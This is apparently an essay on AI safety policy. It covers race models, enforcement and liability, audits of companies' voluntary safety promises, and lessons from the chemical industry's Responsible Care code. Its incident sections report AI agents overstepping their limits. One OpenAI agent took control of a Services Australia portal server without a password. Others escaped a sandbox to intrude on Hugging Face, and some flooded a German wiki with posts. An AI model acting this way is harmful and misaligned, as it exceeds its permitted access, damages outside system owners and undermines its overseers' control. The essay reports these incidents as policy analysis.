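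"Welfare" in these results means the developers' own gains and excludes everyone outside the race. In the basic model, a careless developer bears the whole cost of its disaster, and Han and colleagues get similar results for a short race when the competitors share that cost. A one-in-five chance of failure may be a good bet for a company that can lose only its investment but a terrible one for a city that depends on its software. The model also leaves out customers who would benefit from faster progress, so it could be wrong in either direction. It is a good reason not to impose heavy rules on products that mainly endanger their makers, but it does not show that the public should accept a similar chance of catastrophe.

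A regulator would also need to know the risk and the gain in speed before deciding whether to intervene, but nobody knows these early in a technology's history. Two later versions of the model test whether rules can work without this knowledge. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), careful developers can punish careless ones by slowing them down, for instance by refusing to collaborate with them, or reward other careful developers by helping them work faster. Punishment could stifle useful innovation, while rewards avoided this in several scenarios. Copying a rival's last move, the usual way to sustain cooperation, did not help in a short race.

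*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the other version, in which developers may promise one another to work safely and only those who break the promise are punished. Those who don't promise may race freely. This reduced carelessness inside the trap more than punishment alone did, and left developers free where taking risks was worthwhile. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own safety frameworks would work on a similar principle. But the model's result depends on developers wanting partners who have promised too. A company that doesn't care what its rivals think can decline to promise without any consequence.

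### The enforcement pyramid

Even a well-designed rule needs a regulator that companies take seriously. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite arranged a regulator's options as a pyramid. Persuasion, which regulators use most, forms the base. The levels above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and, at the top, permanent loss of the licence. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up a level each time the company refuses to cooperate and moves back down when the company cooperates.

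Persuasion works better when a company knows that penalties will follow if it refuses. Suppose an inspector phones a developer and asks it to repeat a faulty test. If she can do nothing else, the developer loses nothing by ignoring her. But if each refusal leads to a heavier penalty, and the last one closes the business, a sensible company repeats the test after the phone call. The regulator may hardly ever need to close a business, but its power to do so gives companies a reason to comply with early requests.

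The steps in between matter as well. A regulator whose only penalty was to close a company would almost never use it, because customers and employees would suffer, and companies would know that. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought it a mistake to begin with punishment. Most companies have some wish to behave well, but if they are fined heavily for honest errors, they learn to hide information and call their lawyers.

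Amodei's September essay compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies with the government supervisors who work inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf uses similar reasoning to object that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties back them. An American bank that defies its supervisors can lose the deposit insurance it needs to stay in business. An evaluator such as METR can publish its criticism, which may embarrass a developer, but it can't stop the developer from operating.

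The pyramid's upper steps are missing where developers can train a model without a licence, as in California. The pyramid also doesn't suit every danger. Regulators who follow it forgive first offences, which is reasonable when a company files a report late. But like any backstop, it comes too late if the first offence does irreversible harm.

### Why lawsuits may not be enough

An alternative to binding rules is to leave safety to the courts. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to prevent it without the government writing technical rules. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two approaches in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and identified two circumstances that favour rules.

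One reason is that the harm may exceed what the company can pay. Suppose a developer can save $300 million by skipping tests, but doing so creates a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the tests are well worth their cost. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, its expected payment is 1% of that, or $100 million, and it profits by skipping them. It would need to have more than $30 billion at stake for the threat of a lawsuit to make testing worthwhile. Insurance doesn't solve the problem, because a company has little reason to insure against losses larger than everything it owns. A rule can punish the skipped test itself, long before any damage occurs and with a much smaller penalty.

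The company may also escape a lawsuit altogether, because victims may not know who harmed them or may be unable to prove it. If somebody started an epidemic with a chatbot's help, victims would have to show that the help made a difference, and the records might be gone.

Shavell also gave two reasons to prefer liability. Companies often understand their own risks better than a regulator does, and liability costs little to administer because courts get involved only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must check everyone. The first reason applies strongly to AI, since few officials know as much about a frontier model as the people who trained it. But developers can also know too little about their systems, as when OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026. Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation is adequate alone and that societies usually do best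 with both.

His distinction helps with a dispute about the Hugging Face intrusion. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026), an analysis in an Italian newspaper, argues that the remedy for an agent that escapes a badly configured sandbox is certified containment, prompt reporting and full civil liability for negligent releases, and questions whether the world needs an agreement on the pace of AI. Liability could well be a large part of the remedy for damage on the scale of that incident, which was small. But Amodei fears that a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Liability becomes less effective as the possible damage grows, and that sum would be several years of Anthropic's revenue at the rate of July 2026.

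### How developers now describe the problem

The heads of AI companies have begun to describe their own position in similar terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei warns that commercial incentives can produce a "race to the bottom", and proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check its training and safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

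In the game, evaluators raise q, the chance that someone notices a lapse, but they don't supply F. The other two steps try to change what rivals do. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. He also accepts that promises have limits. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, he calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective way to set the pace, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

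Without a change in the law, such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a joint promise to slow down as such a restriction. If the court decided that the promise had no purpose except to limit competition, making it a "naked" restriction, it would not weigh the benefits. Safety would probably be no defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics forbade members to compete on price, despite the society's argument that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. Companies would take less legal risk if they funded joint research while each set its own timetable, but they would still be racing each other. Developers who want to slow down together may therefore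 need a law that permits them to do so, as well as one that punishes companies that break the agreement.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure the limit in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text left out of its training, and a lower score is better. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 47%. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, and wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor their models better,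 for example with a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors.

He lists several weaknesses himself. Developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Reasoning step by step before answering also makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. A developer that had reached the limit could therefore comply with the agreement while investing in reasoning, unless the "other measurements" that Pachocki also wants were strict enough to prevent it.

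Enforcement is even less developed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* points out that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it would take effect, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would verify compliance. A developer that broke such an agreement would face no fine and would not reliably be caught. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, objects that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

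Publishing the scores also carries some risk. Pachocki acknowledged that they show competitors where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing them. The scores will help developers check on one another if an agreement follows, but *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that without one, rivals who learn they are close behind may race harder.

Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) accuses Amodei of trying to raise his rivals' costs, on the grounds that permanent evaluators give Anthropic an advantage only if the state imposes them on everyone else. It cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to preachers who supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers who supported it because it removed their legal competition. In the game, a careful developer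 wants its rival to bear the cost of testing, and so does a cynical developer that has already paid for its own. Asking for a rule is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives. Accepting costs before rivals have to is better evidence, and Il Foglio's other article concedes that Amodei's offer to admit evaluators is credible because it is expensive.

### Do customers and recruits reward safety?

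Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In the second part of his essay, he explains how this "Race to the Top" works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He considers these forces very strong, though he says the race to the bottom is real.

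This reply disputes the payoffs in the game. The table assumes that skipping tests attracts customers and that nobody objects to a developer getting ahead that way. If news of the skipped tests comes out with probability q and costs the developer R in lost business and staff, skipping costs qR on average. Testing then dominates once qR exceeds 3, which is the same condition as for a fine. The market can therefore deter skipping without a regulator if enough people find out and care enough to leave. At q = 0.25, their leaving would have to reduce the developer's profit by more than $1.2 billion.

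Customers can judge some kinds of safety well, so a company whose coding agent deletes files will lose business quickly. But customers are much less likely to notice that a developer skipped a test for biological weapons, and most of the people such a weapon would hurt are not the developer's customers. Recruits understand these dangers better, but there are far fewer of them, and a developer can hide its lapses from them until they join.

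Anthropic's success is some evidence for Amodei's view. It has a reputation for caution and has overtaken OpenAI in annualised revenue, whereas in the first table the cautious company earns 1 and its rival earns 8. But customers may have chosen Anthropic because its models were better at their work, and Willison took the revenue figures from a Financial Times story about Anthropic's best model struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. Anthropic also preferred the more usable version of Mythos 5 to the one with extra safety training. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) expects profit to guide how technology develops unless regulation changes what is profitable.

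*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs for a different reason. It argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, is in no one's interest, because the resulting dangers threaten the racer too and because racing encourages opponents to race. Suppose a developer took this so seriously that skipping tests while its rival tested was worth 4 to it instead of 8. It would then prefer to test if its rival did, since both testing is worth 5, but it would still skip if it expected its rival to skip. Both testing and both skipping would be stable, and the outcome would depend on whether the developers trusted each other. Two such developers would need a credible way to find out what the other was doing, which an inspector they both trusted could provide, rather than a billion-dollar fine.

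## Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

A developer in a race has a reason to drop an expensive promise as soon as a rival gains ground. AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and enough time has passed to compare some of them with what the companies did.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangers, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks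 to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all 16 companies. They took 30 phrases word for word from the commitments and turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether the company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors. They accepted only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024.

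The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which also advertises the models. They did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this and none got full marks. These low scores are worrying because a thief could run a stolen model without its developer's safeguards.

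But a score of zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep details of their security private. Some of this secrecy was probably unnecessary, since for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass.

High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated content, many of them only because they made no audio or image models. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

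The audit also cannot establish that the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, a larger international group of companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which a model's risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them.

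Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 published theirs around the time of the Paris summit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies that had published a framework and named six that had promised one but not published it, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu.

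Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. The standard was deliberately demanding, and a company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third.

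The wording of the frameworks is more troubling than the scores. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left it unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The Seoul promise depends on that definition, because nobody can show that a company exceeded an intolerable level of risk it never specified.

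Elon Musk's xAI, for example, had a draft framework with specific thresholds by the time of the Paris summit. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded those thresholds. xAI had promised to share its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports them. In August it removed the thresholds from the final version of the framework.

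The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek failed, but only Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral said the index does not suit how it develops its models, which users can download and modify. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and may grade the companies pursuing it harshly, but its ranking of the leaders is close to SaferAI's.

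### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to introduce stricter safeguards. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow the safety procedures.

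Anthropic began to loosen the policy well before it dropped that promise. In October 2024, according to its public log of versions (Anthropic, 2026), it admitted several small lapses, such as finishing a round of tests three days late, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. The same version widened an exception that let Anthropic relax its safeguards because of a rival. At first the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. After the change, it applied if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

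In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which protects the weights of its more dangerous models. The standard no longer required safeguards against sophisticated insiders, whereas the earlier text had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic described the revision as minor, but it relaxed the requirement in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use.

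Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A requirement for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can do a junior researcher's work | Make a written case that the risks are acceptable | No such threshold |
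| Future safety work | Fixed requirements | Public goals, which Anthropic grades itself |
| Overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies did not show that the risk was high, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The federal government had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. A single company might also be unable to meet some of the later requirements, since the research organisation RAND considers the strongest level of security "currently not possible" for anyone.

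Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting this would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic announced on 10 February that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work, but that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. It did publish a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, which covered some of the same material as the written case.

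Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now think such promises are worthless. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that people had easily come to see the policy as a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A LessWrong commenter on Karnofsky's post answered that Anthropic's employees had never described the policy to him as depending on other companies, and that the policy could have said so directly if it did.

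In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep. But they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything. They also argued that if the problem was that no company could realistically stop alone, Anthropic should have been pressing harder for regulation, which Amodei has since done.

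Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before any model had triggered it, so in a narrow sense it did not break the promise. But the promise was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it when it had much to lose by pausing, and rivals, governments and the company's own recruits could not rely on that.

### A threshold reached and a release delayed

Anthropic has so far kept several of its newer promises. It published a Risk Report with the rewrite and another in August. It also set a public goal of building an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, though Anthropic judged the result itself. An earlier goal, to launch ambitious security projects, required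 only that the projects begin.

On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the higher threshold for AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI improves. It based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The first version of the prospectus had warned that Anthropic might not notice such an acceleration until afterwards, and a later version added that this had already happened. Anthropic may have been so frank in the prospectus because a company can be liable to investors for a misleading one.

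Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its own safety goals, such as recording all critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Anthropic recommends the stricter measures to the industry but says it "cannot commit to following" them alone.

Twenty days later, Anthropic delayed the release of its latest model by six weeks and restricted its employees' use of it. Amodei explained in an essay that the programs that detect misuse were not yet good enough for such a capable model (covered in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He added that the delay could go on longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

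Nine months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, it paused a release, at some cost and without any clear obligation. This is good evidence that its managers take the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence for voluntary promises, because the managers relied on their own judgement at the time and could reverse the decision as freely as they made it. The old promise also covered training, but the delay does not. Johnson reports that Amodei meant the pause to nudge other companies towards a larger halt, and that he suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it.

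### Changes at other companies

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Google made one of the AI industry's oldest promises, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford grants that the change may have been right and that freedom to adapt is an advantage of voluntary commitments. But a company can use the same freedom to abandon a promise once the public has lost interest.

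In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The clause resembles the exception that Anthropic had widened six months earlier. Such clauses are reasonable for each company, since a safeguard that competitors don't match may be a heavy burden and prevent little harm. But they are risky in combination, because one developer's careless release can allow all the others to lower their standards to match. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening.

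The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all recently weakened or abandoned the "red lines" at which they had said they would stop development, according to a Korean newspaper report (민, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*). Stuart Russell said that companies were retreating from their promise to release new systems only with adequate safeguards. Some other changes have strengthened companies' commitments. By the time of SaferAI's grading, only Google DeepMind's framework covered all four main types of danger, including harmful manipulation of people.

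### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in an internal test, without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get unpublished data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server follow its instructions without a password, then read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. The direct harm was slight because the portal held national statistics rather than patients' records.

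*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and text messages released by the Australian parliament to trace what happened next. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching through billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September. OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it.

The first delay was a failure of monitoring, like the one before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the second was a decision. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports OpenAI's explanation that it had been "validating and investigating the facts". A company that has just searched billions of runs needs some time to check its findings, but a first warning does not have to be complete, and anyone else who discovered the flaw could have exploited it in the meantime.

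OpenAI also sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, where it went unread for a day and a half. The prime minister's office only heard of it nine days after the email arrived. The Australian government was responsible for that part of the delay, and for failing to notice the intruder in June. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted that investigators should examine why government systems had missed the intruder.

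It is hard to identify a promise that OpenAI broke. In 2023 it committed to sharing information with governments about safety risks and dangerous abilities, but the commitment set no deadline and did not mention the owners of systems that a model might break into. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes a September 2026 statement in which OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

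That statement concerned another incident, which OpenAI had not made public. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day and promised rules for disclosing such cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It sent its email to Services Australia within a week and disclosed six more cases soon afterwards. The public embarrassment may have led OpenAI to act sooner, though it had begun the search that found the Medicare breach well before then.

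OpenAI had moved faster in July, when it took at most four days to admit publicly that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the intrusion was already public and Hugging Face had gone to the police, so OpenAI had little to gain from waiting. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reports that OpenAI later found more outside services affected than it had first announced.

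Anthropic's disclosure of its own test incidents that summer is a better example of openness, because no victim or journalist had forced it to report them. The Medicare case also counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because Australia learned of the breach only when OpenAI reported it. A company that had never searched its records, or had kept the result to itself, would have escaped the criticism. Outsiders can't calculate how often the companies disclose incidents, because they don't know how many have gone unreported.

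### Cheap promises and costly ones

Companies have mostly kept promises that were easy to check and took few resources, such as publishing a framework or a description of a new model, though there are exceptions at Mistral and xAI. They have a worse record on promises that are easy to check but take more resources, such as the computing power OpenAI promised to Jan Leike's team. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it had to give up much to keep it.

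Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are the best counterexample. Anthropic promised them in advance, says it developed better methods of blocking dangerous requests in order to comply, and has kept them in place since May 2025. They took real effort, but Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable, and a developer can run them without falling far behind competitors. A voluntary promise seems able to make a company do something moderately burdensome, but there is much less evidence that it can make a company give up its competitive position.

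Vague promises are harder to judge, because hardly anything would count as breaking them. The White House signatories promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues had to decide what that meant before scoring it, and they gave the point only to Google and Inflection. This vagueness distorts comparisons between companies, because counting breaches favors a company that promises only to act responsibly over one that sets itself a deadline and misses it by three days.

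Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show it was met, fit each signatory's business, and require a public report, for example after six months. Under these conditions, a promise about incidents might require a developer that learns its agent has broken into an outside system to warn the system's owner within three days. OpenAI would have broken that promise in August, 26 days before it sent its email. The accord that AI companies reached with the White House in September 2026 is too new for anyone to audit.

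## What happened when other dangerous industries regulated themselves?

AI companies' safety promises are only a few years old, and outsiders have little data to check them against. The American chemical industry has had a safety code since 1989. Because the law already required chemical plants to report toxic emissions, economists could compare companies that adopted the code with those that did not. American nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate in 1979. It has a better reputation than the chemical code, but its effect is harder to measure because every operator joined.

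### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation because most Americans, according to polls, did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care programme and required every member to adopt it.

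Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each company chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company's chief executive signed a self-assessment every year and sent it to the association. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

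This account comes from King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which used the programme to test two theories. The first is that a code without penalties attracts companies that want to hide a poor record, and members adopt it only on paper. The second is that such a code can still work because leading companies embarrass the laggards, members' values change and good techniques spread at meetings.

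### Members and non-members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of accidental spill that requires emergency action. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so those amounts counted equally. They then estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees, in a given branch of the industry, would normally emit that year. A plant's score was the gap between its actual emissions and this estimate. This method compares a paint factory with other paint factories, after allowing for size. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

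The companies that joined Responsible Care were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They also polluted more than similar companies that stayed out, and after joining they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox controlled for all fixed differences between companies, their estimate relied on the few that joined or left after 1990. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. The study is good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on pollution, and weaker evidence that it slowed that progress.

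The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the improvement sped up after 1990 only among non-members, while members continued at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public pressure at the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, reports a 6% reduction in its members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017 in *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025), but a figure for members alone cannot show whether the programme caused the reduction.

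### More pollution but fewer accidents

Members might have done even worse without the programme if companies joined because they were already struggling to clean up. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of membership from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used conditions at a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey may make membership more attractive to the whole company, but it does not directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If such pressure brings Dow into the programme and the Louisiana plant then pollutes more than comparable plants, membership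 is a plausible cause.

They found that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Emissions across the whole sample were falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of the average decline. One weakness of the method is that a company under pressure in New Jersey might move its dirtiest production to Louisiana whether or not it was a member. The earlier draft, with its smaller sample, found an increase in only some of its calculations. The direction of the effect is probably more reliable than its exact size, and none of these studies found that members cut pollution faster.

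Membership could increase pollution by reducing the outside pressure on a company. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry formed its institution. Government inspectors may also have relaxed. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. A plant's recent conduct does not trigger planned inspections, so inspectors seem to have trusted members more merely because they belonged.

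The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. They counted only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Matching each member's plant with a similar plant outside the programme instead gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100.

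*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, gives reasons to prefer the smaller number. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 per 100 a year compared with 1.12, so the favourable result depends on a model's estimate of how many more they would have had without the programme. That model predicts 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants but 6.70 of the kinds that the codes address, which is impossible because the first figure should include the second. The larger estimate was also significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. But a reduction of 0.66 from a rate of about 2.25 would still be nearly 30%, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran value the damage avoided at $180 million a year.

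They think the same programme had opposite effects because companies gain more financially from preventing accidents than from cutting emissions. An accident destroys a company's equipment, injures its workers and raises its insurance and liability costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive, and workers will help because they are the ones in danger. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, while much of the benefit goes to neighbours who cannot charge the company for the harm. The annual report that a chief executive had to sign may have drawn attention to improvements that were already worthwhile for the company, but it did not make unprofitable ones profitable.

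A similar division seems likely in AI. An industry code might help developers fix faults that already lose them customers, but it would probably do less to stop them from skipping tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Most of the harm from those skipped tests, as with emissions, would fall on people outside the industry.

### Outside certification

Critics of Responsible Care had long complained that nobody checked it. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about policies the programme required them to make public. About 19 answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of plants were able and willing to give the information. From 2005 every member had to obtain certification from an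 independent auditor every three years.

Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study, wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the industry first resisted his findings but then responded constructively, with new leadership, outside verification and a way to discipline members. He thought early research suggested that these changes were helping.

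Later studies found no clear benefit from certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' accidents after certification with the change at other companies over the same period, and found no statistically significant effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) made the same comparison for emissions at 821 plants and found no discernible effect. Serious accidents are so rare that the first study could have missed a modest improvement. Plants emit chemicals every year, so a shortage of events is less likely to explain the second result.

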